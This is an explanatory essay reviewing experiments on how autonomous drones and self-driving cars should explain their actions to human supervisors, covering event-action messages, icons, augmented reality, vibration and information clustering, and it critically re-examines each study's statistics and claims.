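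The workers' comments help explain what went wrong. The two researchers sorted them into six themes, counting a complaint once per person. The most common complaint, with 22 mentions, was that things happened too fast. Nineteen of these mentions came from the three videos with two events. Fifteen people had difficulty recognising objects in the video streams, ten of them in video 1, where a drone had mistaken an object for a person. One worker described feeling that they had missed things while moving from the map on the left to the video on the right.

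Seven workers who watched the detailed video mentioned having to decide where to look, while none who watched the minimal video with the same events did. This is the best evidence that the box competed for attention, but it is not strong, because five people made the same complaint about video 2, which had one event and no box. The minimal and detailed videos each drew two complaints about too much information at once.

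In the detailed video, 87 per cent of workers knew about the mist, but only 25 per cent recognised that the other drone had switched from searching to tracking a possible victim. The 25 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 48 per cent who supposedly understood both drones' actions, so the two figures probably come from different questions. The experts, by contrast, paid more attention to the possible victim than to the mist. One suggested leaving out weather alerts because they mattered little and could confuse people.

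Sometimes a lapse had a sensible reason. One worker saw a drone's notice about mist, then checked the heights of the other drones whose paths it crossed, in case they collided, and never validated the mist report. That counts as a failure in an awareness score, although a supervisor who prevents a collision is doing the job well.

### Could the 16 points be chance?

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang describe the minimal explanation as having produced an improvement of about 16 per cent in comprehension. They report no significance test and do not state how many workers saw each video. It is still possible to work out the most favourable case. Suppose that nobody saw videos 1, 2 and 5, and that all 78 workers were split equally between the other two, with 39 in each group. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such groups would typically vary by chance, would be:

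√(0.64 × 0.36 / 39 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 39) ≈ 0.111

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 per cent margin of error, about 22 percentage points. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 6 points in favour of detailed explanations to 38 points in favour of minimal ones. If the two kinds worked equally well, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 16 points in either direction about one time in six.

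The real groups were smaller. If participants were split evenly across the five videos, about 16 people watched each one, which raises the margin of error to 34 points. The difference would then amount to two or three people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 16 points, a study would need roughly 150 people per video, nearly twice the total for all five videos in this study.

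Despite these caveats, the best estimate is still that the detailed version did worse, and a designer who has to choose today might reasonably rely on that estimate. The multiple-choice scores add little support, however, because they came from the same workers watching the same videos.

The result is also uncertain because the researchers discarded 31 answers, more than a quarter of those collected, as vague or irrelevant. They judged awareness from the written answers that remained. Some of the 31 workers were no doubt careless, but others may have written vaguely because the display had confused them, and a study of overload needs their answers. If more of these confused workers had watched the detailed video, the true gap is larger than 16 points, and if more had watched the minimal one, it is smaller.

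### What the comparison leaves open

Even with far more people, the comparison could not have shown that the length of the text made the difference, because the videos also differed in other ways. When a drone was confident, the display replaced the box of reasons and flight changes with a coloured border in the side panel. Video 3 therefore had a short message and a coloured border, while video 4 had the same message, the box, and camera frames. The detail may have done harm, but the border may equally have helped, or people may have looked at the camera frames for too long.

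The results for Video 5 also fit poorly with the idea that more detail reduces understanding. The video had two simultaneous events and the study does not list it as having minimal explanations, yet 70 per cent of workers understood both actions, more than in the minimal video. Workload was also lower. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest this was because people did not have to look back and forth between map and video. That is plausible, but a drone asking for rescue is also easier to understand than one that reports mist under a clear sky.

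There was no mist in either video of the main comparison, so a worker could apparently count as aware of the event by knowing what the drone had reported and how it had responded. The 64 and 48 per cent are best read as the shares of people who took in both messages. They are weak evidence of how many understood the conditions over the search area, and people often accepted false reports.

The measurements cannot support the paper's conclusion that event-action pairs, graphical animation and information clustering improved situation awareness while keeping cognitive load low. All five videos used the redesigned display, and no group watched a version without the pairs or without graphical cues. Of the three features, only the clustered box differed between the two matched videos, and the video with the box had worse results. Median workload was above 80 in both of these videos, which does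 not fit the claim of low cognitive load.

A comparison with the first version does not fill the gap. Before the redesign, 83 per cent of the students failed to follow simultaneous events, against 36 per cent of the workers who later saw the minimal video, but the two groups watched different recordings. The student figure also included anyone who could not validate an event, which is harder than knowing that a drone reported it.

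The evidence for the three ideas therefore comes mostly from comments and from what individuals did. Some workers mentioned checking the pictures in the explanation box. In video 5, all but one of the experts noticed the mechanical failure and said they would have taken control. These observations show that people used the new features, but not that anyone would have missed the failure if the controller icon had not blinked.

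The result also conflicts with the 2023 simulator experiment, in which greater transparency went with better awareness and a lower workload. One possible reason is that nobody in the drone study could pause, practise with the display or learn which messages to ignore. A box that overwhelms a newcomer in 90 seconds might help someone who has used it for a month.

### What the group did next

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang acknowledged that their participants only watched recordings, and planned an interactive study with more experts. In his doctoral dissertation, *Human-Drone Collaborations in Human-on-the-Loop Emergency Response Systems* (2022), Agrawal still calls the results "initial guidelines". Since then the group has mostly developed the drones' abilities. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) sets out what DroneResponse must record about each drone, such as its current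 task and progress, so that a display can make the drones observable and predictable. Explanations could draw on this information, but the paper doesn't test how people respond to them.

The group's newer drones have much more to explain. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to judge whether an object is a clue and what it implies for the search. In a simulated search for a lost girl, a drone spotted a red hat by a lake. The software matched the hat to the girl's description and proposed searching the water. It then asked the operator to approve the change of plan, because the existing plan still had more support. A supervisor would need to follow several steps of reasoning to understand this proposal, compared with only one for "mist, flying lower".

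Cleland-Huang and colleagues also give rules for when a drone should notify its supervisor and when it should ask permission. If one search strategy is clearly the most probable, say at 65 per cent, the drone may act freely within it but needs approval to leave it. If several strategies are about equally probable, the drone may switch among them but must notify the supervisor. Notifications would therefore tend to increase when the search is most uncertain and the supervisor already has the most to think about. The researchers tested the system in simulation and did not study supervisors using it, so whether people could keep up is unknown. In 2025 they were still consulting rescue experts on whether the requests for human input came at the right moments.

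*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) covers communication in the other direction, from operator to drone. An operator can tell a drone to go right by voice, gesture or button. The drone checks the terrain and the positions of other drones, then carries out the movement, shortens it or refuses. The prototype has worked in a laboratory with a simple simulated drone, but outdoor experiments with real aircraft are still to come. A supervisor may need a refusal explained, particularly if they gave the order because they had seen something the drone had not.

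Other groups have done more with people who can act as well as watch. In *FleetScape* (2026), six expert pilots supervised fleets of drones on a mixed-reality table that displays the fleet in three dimensions. The researchers used both SAGAT and SART, but to study the spatial display and fleet size, not how drones should explain themselves. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) came closer to the original question. In a field trial, firefighters used an interactive display of the events that drones had identified and the decisions they had made. The trial found that the drones made exploring the environment more efficient, but the researchers still considered human supervision of the drones' decisions necessary. The study mainly examined how firefighters perceived the drones rather than how much they knew while supervising them.

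## Does it help to state the event together with the machine's action?

A drone that changes its flight because of mist can report three things: the event it detected (mist), the action it took in response (flying lower and slower), and the reason for the action (to see the ground better). An event-action pair states the first two and omits the reason. In a driving simulator, people steered better when a car announced both an obstacle and its braking than when it announced only the braking. It is much less certain whether the pair is also better than the event alone.

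### From a long explanation to a pair

The first version of DroneResponse showed the event in a label and the action in a separate box. This is clear with one drone, but with two, a supervisor might see "mist" beside drone 1, "person" beside drone 3, and separate boxes about flying lower and tracking. Only the colours of the boxes showed which drone each belonged to. If she matched them wrongly, she would think drone 3 had flown lower to see the person more closely. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang moved the action into the label to prevent such wrong mental models, and because several students had asked for shorter pop-ups.

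The event and the action also each supply information the other lacks. If the message is only "Mist detected", the supervisor cannot tell whether the drone has adapted or is still flying at 60 metres and missing everything below. "Flying lower and slower" does not give the cause. The message appears beside the drone's icon, so it need not name the drone.

Suppose that drone 3 would otherwise display this explanation:

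> Drone 3's camera has detected mist over the western valley. The drone is descending from 60 to 35 metres and slowing from 8 to 4 metres per second to keep the ground in view. It remains in search mode.

To turn it into a pair, a designer keeps the mist and the change in flight, replaces the figures with a general description, and cuts the rest. This reduces 39 words to six: "Mist detected: flying lower and slower." The supervisor loses little except the reason, since the map shows the drone's position and the side panel shows its status. If there is a power line nearby, the new height may be worth keeping, and "Mist detected: descending to 35 metres" would be the better pair.

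In theory, stating the event with the action should support comprehension as well as perception. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a self-driving car's explanation as a combination of the traffic scenario, the action, its cause and the time of delivery. It links the action to perception and the cause to comprehension. By this scheme, a supervisor who reads the event and action for drone 3 notices the descent and understands it, though she still has to work out that drone 4 will descend next. But the scheme only classifies what a message contains, and people do not always take in what they read.

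### A car that announced its braking

The closest controlled test of stating the event together with the machine's action is *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014; usually cited as 2015), a Stanford University study. It put 64 students in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang, where they drove a 12-kilometre course for about half an hour. The students steered, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as a jaywalker or debris in the road. Each student heard either one kind of spoken message before the car braked or no message.

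| What the car announced | Words | Name in the paper | Average number of times drivers strayed over the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action alone | "Car is braking" | How | 2.81 |
| Event alone | "Obstacle ahead" | Why | Plotted, but not stated |
| Both | "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | How + why | 1.06 |
| Nothing | None | Control | Plotted, but not stated |

The paper's names for the messages are confusing, because "Obstacle ahead" is an event in the drone researchers' terms. No group heard a reason, such as "to avoid a collision". The experiment therefore compared the event-action pair with the event alone and the action alone, and did not test the effect of adding a reason.

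Drivers who heard both the event and the machine's action strayed over the road edge 1.75 fewer times, on average, than those who heard only the action. Given 16 drivers in each group and the spread the paper reports, the true difference is probably between about 0.8 and 2.7, so adding the event seems to have helped.

It is less clear whether adding the action to the event helped. Koo and colleagues describe driving as safest when drivers heard both, but they report no direct test of both against the event alone. They also found that drivers who heard only the event ("Obstacle ahead") drove no better than those who heard nothing. Their statement that event messages led to better driving therefore holds only in comparison with the action alone ("Car is braking").

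The researchers also recorded collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic-light violations and driving time, and found no significant effect on any of them. Based on their test statistic, chance alone would produce a road-edge pattern this strong about 1.1 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one of the six measures would show such a pattern by chance is about 6 per cent, assuming that the measures are independent. This is reasonable evidence for a small study, but the study needs repeating.

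Later papers, such as the one by Avetisyan and colleagues, also report that the pair produced the highest cognitive workload, but Koo and colleagues did not measure workload. They found that drivers who heard the pair felt more anxious and annoyed, and suggested in their discussion that this was because hearing two things at once had overloaded them.

Even the finding about feelings is uncertain, because the reported scores don't match the scoring method described. According to the paper, the researchers averaged ratings on a ten-point scale for "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated", then reversed them so that a higher score meant a better mood. Yet drivers who were told both the event and the action scored 15.57, which is impossible for an average on that scale and higher than the 11.75 scored by the drivers reported to be in the best mood. The researchers probably added up the three ratings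 and did not reverse them, in which case hearing both did annoy people more. If they did reverse them, the drivers who heard both were in the better mood.

Koo and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor driving with "Car is braking". The message may have made drivers feel that the car was in charge, and so become passive even about steering, which the car was not doing. Or it may have left them wondering why the car was braking. They did not test either explanation. If the first is right, it would matter a great deal for supervisors on the loop, who have less to do than these drivers.

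### When people lack the action instead

The Stanford simulator could not reproduce the feeling of slowing down, but it played a braking sound and pushed back through the pedal, so "Car is braking" told the students little they would not have noticed a moment later. Messages about the action may be more useful when people cannot feel or see it coming. In *Designing Alert Systems in Takeover Transitions*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take over. They compared messages about what the car would do ("what will"), the reason for the request ("why"), and both together.

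According to Avetisyan and colleagues' summary of the results, drivers found the alerts easier to use and more useful when they included the car's future action, with or without the cause. They found alerts that gave only the cause less useful. This is nearly the reverse of the Stanford result, where the action alone was the weak message. But the two studies measured different things, and a driver can find an alert useful and still take over badly. In 2022, Avetisyan and colleagues wrote that there was still no direct evidence that such information improved drivers' situation awareness.

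The two results are compatible if stating the event or the machine's action helps people who could not easily find it out for themselves. A remote drone supervisor often lacks both pieces of information, because she cannot feel the drone descend and a grey camera image may not show that it has met mist. This is a good argument for telling her both, but it relies on an analogy with people sitting in cars.

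*Understanding User Needs in Automated Vehicle Explanations* (2025) reports a more recent comparison, based on interviews with 17 American drivers who watched three short videos filmed from inside an automated car. Five heard only the action, such as "Rerouting", five heard only the cause, such as "Severe accident ahead", five heard both, and two heard neither. Here too, the "why" message was an event.

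Four of the five participants who heard only actions said they had to work harder to interpret the car's behaviour, and one kept second-guessing why it was turning. All five who heard only events said the messages helped them understand their surroundings, but three had to make an effort to work out what the car was doing. All five who heard both described the experience positively. Two said it reduced mental strain, although three thought sound and visuals together could be too much in places such as a busy city.

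These comments suggest that hearing both the event and the action may not always take more effort than hearing only one. Leaving one out saves listening time, but people may then have to work out the missing part. The interviews only suggest this explanation, because each group had just five people and the study didn't test what they knew.

Preference is a poor guide to performance. In a simulator study reported in Manhua Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, 39 drivers preferred more information, but it may have slowed their responses to hazards. In the Stanford study, steering was best with the message that drivers apparently liked least.

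### Can a supervisor judge an action without its reason?

One objection to stating only the event and the action is that, without the reason, a supervisor can follow a decision but can't judge it. The usual reply is that the event makes the reason clear. Anyone who knows that a drone searches with a camera can work out why it flies lower in mist, and stating the reason would only give the supervisor more to read while other drones need her attention.

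The reply is right about mist, but not about events that could lead to several sensible actions. A DroneResponse drone normally returns to its launch point when its battery runs low, but it can be made to land at the nearest pad instead. The supervisor cannot tell from "Battery low: landing at pad 2" whether the drone could have reached its launch point. She would need to know this if she had planned to fit a new battery there and send the drone out again. Some of the drivers in the 2025 interviews likewise wanted to know whether the car was prioritizing safety, efficiency or comfort, which the event and the action alone do not show.

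However, a reason helps the supervisor judge only whether the action suits the event, not whether the event is real. If drone 3 reports mist when the sky is clear, adding "to see the ground better" makes the message more persuasive but no more accurate. To find the error, she needs evidence of the event, such as a camera image. But if she knows that drone 4 is descending only to improve its view, and she sees a power line below it, she can tell it to stay at its present height and fly more slowly.

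Some reasons do not help a supervisor check the machine's action, because they are also used to support a different action. In sample dialogues that Atakishiyev and colleagues publish, one answer justifies driving straight on by saying that the car is in the middle lane of a highway with no other vehicle in its lane. Another answer gives the same fact as the reason for a U-turn.

A sensible rule would be to state the event and the action by default, and to add the reason when several actions would be plausible responses to the event. Which actions seem plausible depends on the supervisor. An experienced pilot may know why a drone chose pad 2, while a volunteer on her first search may not know why mist matters. None of these studies tested event, action and reason separately, so the rule is based on argument rather than on measurements of awareness.

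### Pairing, brevity and placement

Drone 3's pair differs from the long explanation in three ways: it states the event together with the action, it is shorter, and it sits beside the icon. The Stanford study is the best evidence that stating them together helps. Its pair was the longest of the three messages, so brevity cannot explain why drivers did better with it than with the action alone. In the drone study, people seemed to do better without the box of details, but every group saw a pair, so the study could not test whether pairing the event with the action helps.

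One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of brevity. In *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024) asked people online to choose what to do when a drone handed over control. In one scenario, strong winds at high altitude make the drone unstable. An operator who looked only at the camera picture might climb to avoid a mountain, but the right response is to descend out of the wind.

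Some participants heard the full sentence "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude," which takes 3.2 seconds to say. Others heard "Strong wind! High altitude!", which takes 2.1 seconds. People chose the right response more often when a spoken message accompanied highlighted icons, but they were no faster or more accurate with the fragments than with the full sentences.

If shorter messages help, then, it may be because they leave out information people did not need, rather than because they use fewer words for the same information. But Gundappa and colleagues allowed ten seconds for the request and up to seven more for a response, so saving one second could hardly matter. It might matter more to someone reading messages from four drones at once. The messages in their study also contained no action, because the drone left the action to the operator.

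The effect of where the event and action are displayed remains untested. The Stanford messages were spoken and came from the only car the driver had to think about. In the drone study, the pair always appeared beside its drone's icon, and no group saw the same words in a side panel. Putting the pair beside the icon is an easy and sensible precaution against confusing one drone's actions with another's, but none of these experiments measured how often people make that mistake or whether the pair prevents it.

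## Do icons, animation, sound and touch direct attention better than text?

The event-action pair beside drone 3's icon helps only if the supervisor looks at it. A cue can draw her attention, as a blinking icon or a buzz against her back does, and it can convey meaning, as the words "Mist detected" do. Icons, flashes and vibrations are probably better than text at drawing attention, but they usually need words or a picture to explain what has happened. But few experiments have compared a cue with the same information in text, and several measured how much people trusted a display rather than what they knew.

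### Why a blinking icon gets noticed

Salience is how strongly something stands out from its surroundings, as a red icon does among grey ones or a moving icon among still ones. People see fine detail only in a small area around where they are looking. Outside that area they cannot read words, but they are still good at detecting movement and sudden change. A supervisor studying the map can therefore notice that something at the edge of the screen has started to blink, but she has to look at it to see what it is.

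Blinking also gives the operator more than one chance to notice a change. If a drone's status changes from "Active" to "Needs human control" while she is looking elsewhere, she discovers it only by reading the words. A blinking icon keeps changing, so she may still notice it several seconds later.

Because salience depends on contrast, each alert is less noticeable when many appear at once. If one drone's icon blinks, the supervisor knows where to look, but if all four blink, she has to read four messages in whatever order she finds them. One expert who watched the search drones in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study had time to read the details for only one drone, at the bottom of the screen. Another found it hard to know what to focus on because so much was happening.

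Where people look depends on more than salience. Wickens's SEEV model (salience, effort, expectancy, value) predicts that people look more often at places that stand out, where they expect new information, and where that information matters to their task, and less often at places that take effort to reach, such as a panel on the far side of the screen. Value presumably explains why the drone experts attended more to a possible victim than to the mist. If the model is right, a cue is most useful for an unexpected event in a place people seldom check.

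### The drones' coloured borders and blinking controller

The coloured border around a confident drone's entry in the side panel is meant to draw the supervisor's eyes to that drone's status and video. The border has no words, so she has to match its colour to an icon on the map and read the message there. Some people found this difficult, and one worker described trying to figure out which colour in one window belonged to which drone in the other.

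The border also didn't reliably show what deserved attention. In the video with minimal explanations, both drones had high confidence levels, so the one that falsely reported mist got the same kind of border as the one that had found a person.

The blinking controller icon, with the words "Needs Manual control", appeared much more selectively, only when a drone needed someone to take over. Six of the seven experts noticed the failure it marked.

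However, there was no version without the cue, and the display also stated in plain text that the drone's command to return to its launch point had failed and that the drone needed human control to prevent a crash. The experts may have noticed the problem because of the blinking or because they read the message. They were also watching a 90-second video in which they could expect something to happen. In a better test, after an hour of uneventful searching, half of the supervisors would see the icon blink along with the text, and the other half would see only the text.

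Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend icons and animations over text descriptions. They cite a book on visual communication for this, but their own experiment did not compare the two.

### Highlighting what people would otherwise miss

Augmented reality adds computer graphics to a person's view of the real world, for example by drawing a box around a pedestrian on a car's windscreen. In *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested such boxes on 20 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself and stopped at junctions, where the drivers had to monitor the traffic. At some junctions, red boxes appeared around certain pedestrians and blue boxes around certain cars. One second later, the researchers froze the scene, removed all the road users, and asked the drivers where those road users had been.

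Overall, drivers correctly placed 60 per cent of the highlighted road users and 52 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. These overall figures combine opposite effects. In light traffic, with about five road users at a junction, highlighting clearly helped drivers notice a pedestrian crossing on the far side. In dense traffic, with about ten, it made them worse at placing the cars in the middle of their view.

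Gao and colleagues suggest that the cars already stood out, so the boxes gave drivers more to look at without adding information, when they were already busy. The pedestrian was easy to overlook, so a box could help more. This is plausible, but the researchers tested many combinations of road user and traffic, and the statistical evidence of harm for the central cars is weak enough that the result might not recur. The evidence of a benefit for the pedestrian is much stronger.

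The experiment also shows why drawing attention is not enough. The time drivers spent looking at a road user correlated only 0.12 with whether they could place it afterwards. The questions covered only perception, so a driver could answer them all correctly without understanding that a pedestrian was about to step in front of the car.

On the moor, this would favour a box around a faint shape in the heather over one around a walker in a bright orange jacket. But the software has to detect the faint shape first, and the camera may miss the same things a supervisor is likely to miss.

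### Pictures with and without words

Designers also need to know what to show. Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019), in *I Drive — You Trust*, interviewed eight people about how self-driving cars work and then tested an explanation screen on 16. The screen could show nine elements, including the car's route, the range of its sensors, the objects it had detected, and their predicted motion. The detected objects and their predicted motion mattered most for understanding a situation, while the sensors and their range mattered less.

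Predicted motion is a good candidate for a picture because an arrow can show direction and distance at a glance, whereas a sentence would need several clauses. Wiegand and colleagues also found that people's situation awareness rose significantly after they saw the explanation. But the extra information alone could have caused that rise, so the result does not show that the pictures worked better than text giving the same facts would have.

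In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021) compared four displays that gave similar information in the same situations. They had found no earlier study that did this. Twenty people rode through a virtual city in a self-driving car that braked for a child, a blind person and a dog. Each person rode with every display and also without one.

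| Display | How it marked the hazard | Did it include words? | Average trust rating | How well it helped people judge the car's intention (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-up display | Warning triangle in a fixed place on the windscreen | Yes | 5.44 | 6.20 |
| Augmented reality | Turquoise circle that moved with the hazard | Yes | 5.69 | 6.15 |
| Priority colours | Colours on all road users above a set priority, throughout the ride | Yes | 5.41 | 6.10 |
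| Light band | Strip below the windows that flashed in the hazard's direction | No | 5.48 | 5.35 |
| None | No marking | No | 3.80 | 2.10 |

People trusted the car more and felt safer with any of the four displays than with none, but there were few differences among the four. Colley and colleagues' conclusion that how a car displays the relevant information is of minor importance goes too far, because three of the displays contained the same kind of event-action sentence, such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street". That sentence may have produced most of the benefit, whatever graphics surrounded it. With only 20 people, the study could also have missed modest differences.

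The light band was the only display without words, and people rated it significantly lower than the other three for conveying what the car intended to do, but far higher than no display. A flash in the right direction was apparently enough for people to find the child and guess what the car would do, but it was less clear than a sentence. The priority colours gave people the most to look at, and people rated them more mentally demanding than the head-up display.

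These ratings of trust, safety and clarity do not test awareness. The passengers also could not intervene, so they never had to use what they had learned. One factual question came close to a test, in which people estimated how far away the car could recognise a hazard. The displays appeared at 17 metres, but the average estimates were about 7 to 9.5 metres with a display and 4.5 metres without one. People who saw a display thus trusted the car more but still greatly underestimated how far away it could detect a hazard.

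### Augmented reality against a phone with the same information

A new display often shows more than the old one, so any benefit may come from the extra information rather than from the graphics. Qu, Fronk and colleagues avoided this problem in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (September 2026) by giving two groups the same information in different forms.

Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot in a cluttered room that stood in for a collapsed building. The robot went ahead to find tables with word puzzles, and the person followed and solved them. Half of the participants wore glasses that showed a red sphere above the robot, even when furniture hid the robot. Arrows on the floor showed the next 4.5 metres of the robot's path, a dashed line led to the next table, and a small map appeared in the corner of the view. The other half had the same map and routes on a phone. They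 wore the glasses too, so that the researchers could track their eyes and both groups had the same restricted view of the room.

The researchers froze the task three times and used SAGAT to test all three levels of awareness, both of the robot and of the room. Just before the first freeze, a remote-controlled car drove across the participant's path. Thirteen of the 15 people with augmented reality knew where the robot was, compared with seven of the 15 with phones. This was the only individual question on which they found a clear advantage for augmented reality. People with augmented reality were not reliably better at understanding what the robot was doing, predicting where it would go, or noticing the car, an overhead obstacle or a passer-by.

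Even the advantage in locating the robot is uncertain. The researchers compared the groups on three questions about perceiving the robot, and after a standard correction for three comparisons, the difference at the first freeze would narrowly miss statistical significance. They suggest that the second question was too easy and that people could hear the robot at the third freeze. If so, the robot's noise served as a cue that a distant supervisor would not have.

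The eye-tracking data may explain why people learned no more about the room. The phone users directed 65 per cent of their fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on something, at the phone. The augmented-reality users directed only 35 per cent at the small map, but they directed another 28 per cent at the graphics in the room, so both groups had only about 30 per cent left for the room itself.

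The augmented-reality group did no better on the questions about their surroundings, but they agreed less strongly that the interface drew their attention away from the real environment. They also seemed slightly more confident that they would notice unexpected changes, although this difference could be chance. A study that used only these ratings would probably have reported that augmented reality improved awareness of the room.

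Qu and colleagues recommend using such graphics sparingly, for example by replacing a continuous path with occasional signs at difficult points. They expect the graphics to take up less of experienced users' attention, but have not tested this. Their participants moved around the room with the robot, so the result applies only loosely to someone at a desk. Still, arrows and boxes drawn over a drone's video could similarly draw attention away from the heather.

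### Spreading messages across the senses

A supervisor watching four video streams already has plenty to look at, so it seems sensible to send her some messages by sound or touch. According to Wickens's multiple-resource theory, people have partly separate mental capacities for seeing and hearing, for spatial and verbal information, and for perceiving and responding. Two tasks interfere with each other more when they draw on the same capacities. Listening to a message should therefore interfere less with searching a video than reading it would, and researchers have extended the argument to touch.

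The capacities are only partly separate because people have to think to understand a message, whichever sense they receive it through. The theory therefore predicts that using different senses reduces interference but does not eliminate it.

There is some good evidence that icons, animation, sound and touch direct attention better than text. Wang and colleagues cite two meta-analyses. In one from 2006, adding touch to a display improved performance, especially when workload was high. In one from 2026, touch worked better than visual signals for asking drivers to take over during visually demanding tasks. In the online drone experiment by Gundappa and colleagues, adding speech to highlighted icons helped people choose the right response.

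Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*, had 41 novices drive a simulated racetrack, watch an automated car drive it for four laps, and then drive it again. The car explained where to steer ("Move the car to the left edge of the track") and why (for example, to keep speed through the next bend). One group heard only where to steer, another heard both, and a third heard the reasons but saw the route as a green line on the track. A control group received no explanation.

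The people who saw the line improved their position on the track by about 0.3 metres on average compared with the control group. Those who heard everything did not improve significantly more than the control group. Many of them described the amount of information as overwhelming, even though the car never gave them two messages at once and they did not have to drive while they listened.

Speech failed to help, although multiple-resource theory seems to favour it for driving, which relies heavily on vision. Kaufman and colleagues argue that this was because people had to convert the words "left edge" into an exact place on the track, whereas the line showed them the place directly. On this view, designers should choose a sense with capacity to spare and also match the form of a message to its content, using pictures for positions and routes and words for reasons.

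That advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than it may appear. The people who heard only where to steer also improved their position by about 0.3 metres, so spoken directions were clear enough to follow. They made smaller gains in top speed and acceleration than the control group, perhaps because they were concentrating on position. The researchers compared each group's driving with the control group's, but did not compare the line directly with the all-spoken version. Workload was lowest with the line and highest with everything spoken, but those differences could be due to chance. The study also measured how well people learned to drive, not how much they knew about a situation while supervising.

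Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, studied a task closer to supervision, using a simulator of a partly automated car that sometimes suspended its automation unexpectedly. People had better attention and mode awareness (knowing what the automation is and is not currently doing) when the interface used several senses to indicate the automation's limits. The benefits depended on the driving context. Because the comparison was with a basic visual interface, the benefits may have come from the information about the limits as much as from the use of several senses.

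### Vibration on the back and in the seat

Wang and colleagues' hazard-monitoring experiment at Cranfield University, published in October 2026, is unusual because it tested vibration by itself. The 18 participants wore a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. A one-second vibration on the back indicated the direction of each approaching vehicle or drone. For drones, a vibration on the upper chest or abdomen also indicated whether the hazard was coming from above or below. Participants used only the screens in some trials, only the vest in others, and both in the rest.

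| Information | Ground vehicle: self-rated awareness | Ground vehicle: workload | Drone: self-rated awareness | Drone: workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 4.6 | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 4.8 | 21.5 | 5.8 |

Across the two kinds of vehicle, people rated their awareness significantly higher with the vest, with or without the screens, than with the screens alone. Workload did not change significantly. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough for hazard awareness and requires no extra effort. With only 18 people, however, the experiment had little chance of detecting a modest rise in workload.

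The awareness scores are also questionable because they come from SART, which gives higher scores when a situation feels less demanding. People who monitored the drone with the screens switched off scored 5.5 points higher than people who could see the screens. About 3.3 of those points came from lower ratings for demand, and only about 2 from higher ratings for understanding. People who cannot see the 14 drones around their own may well find the situation simpler without knowing more about it. When Wang and colleagues analysed understanding separately, the vest alone was not significantly better than the screens alone, but the combination was better than either.

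The participants also reported how many objects had approached, from where, and in what order. Those answers would have tested their awareness, but the published results contain only the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that people felt better informed with the vest, but not whether they were more aware of the objects.

The study also didn't test whether vibration draws attention. A beep announced the hazard in every trial, after only about ten seconds of monitoring, so everyone already knew when to pay attention, and the vest added information about direction.

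Other studies that Wang and colleagues review do concern alerts. Vibrating seats have shortened the time drivers take to resume control of automated cars, although in one study the drivers also steered somewhat less steadily. Drivers responded faster to a vibration that stayed in one place than to one that moved across the seat. In Wang and colleagues' own pilot tests, sweeping vibrations worked for one hazard but confused people when there were several, so the team used simple taps instead. Moving vibrations, like animation on a screen, seem to stop helping when several things move at once.

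### What vibration and flashing cannot convey

A vibration can signal that something is happening, roughly where, and how urgent it is. Flashing can do much the same on a screen. Neither can easily convey what the machine has detected, what it has done about it, or why, unless people learn a code. The Cranfield participants needed eight to ten minutes of practice just to link vibrations to directions. A designer could add one rhythm for mist and another for a failing motor, but the supervisor would have to remember the difference when she was busiest. She also couldn't go back and check a vibration, as she could a written message.

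On the moor, a failing motor would justify a buzz, a blinking icon and the words "Motor failing: needs manual control". The mist would need only the event-action pair beside the drone's icon, because the drone has already adapted and the supervisor can read the message when she has time. If both events set off the buzz, she would have to read the screen to find out whether each buzz mattered.

Sound and touch have their clearest advantage when the supervisor is not looking at the display. A vibrating seat might have made the Tempe supervisor look up from her phone several seconds earlier, but she would still have had to find the pedestrian herself and guess whether the car would brake.

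## Does it help to put related information in one place?

A blinking icon can draw a supervisor's eyes to a drone, but she may then have to gather what she needs from the map, the status panel and the video. Information clustering means placing everything needed to understand or check one decision in one part of the display. It probably helps when she has to combine several facts into one judgement, but it can do harm when she needs only one of those facts or when something important happens outside the cluster. Much of the evidence comes from cockpit displays, headsets and teaching materials, so it applies only indirectly to people who supervise autonomous systems.

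### Checking a report in three places, or in one

Suppose drone 3 reports a person in the heather, and the supervisor wants to check the report before sending a rescue team up the hill. If the related information is scattered across the display, she has to look in three places and then return to the first.

| What she needs | Where she finds it | What she has to remember as she moves on |
|---|---|---|
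| The claim | Label beside the blue icon on the map | The blue drone has reported a person near the stone wall |
| The drone's height and mode | Blue entry in the status panel | The same, and that the drone is at 35 metres |
| The evidence | One of four video feeds | Whether the shape is a person, and which drone filmed it |
| The place to send the team | The map again | |

She can go wrong at each step. If she opens drone 2's video by mistake, she will see empty heather and may dismiss a true report. Even if she opens the right video, the shape may be out of view by the time she looks.

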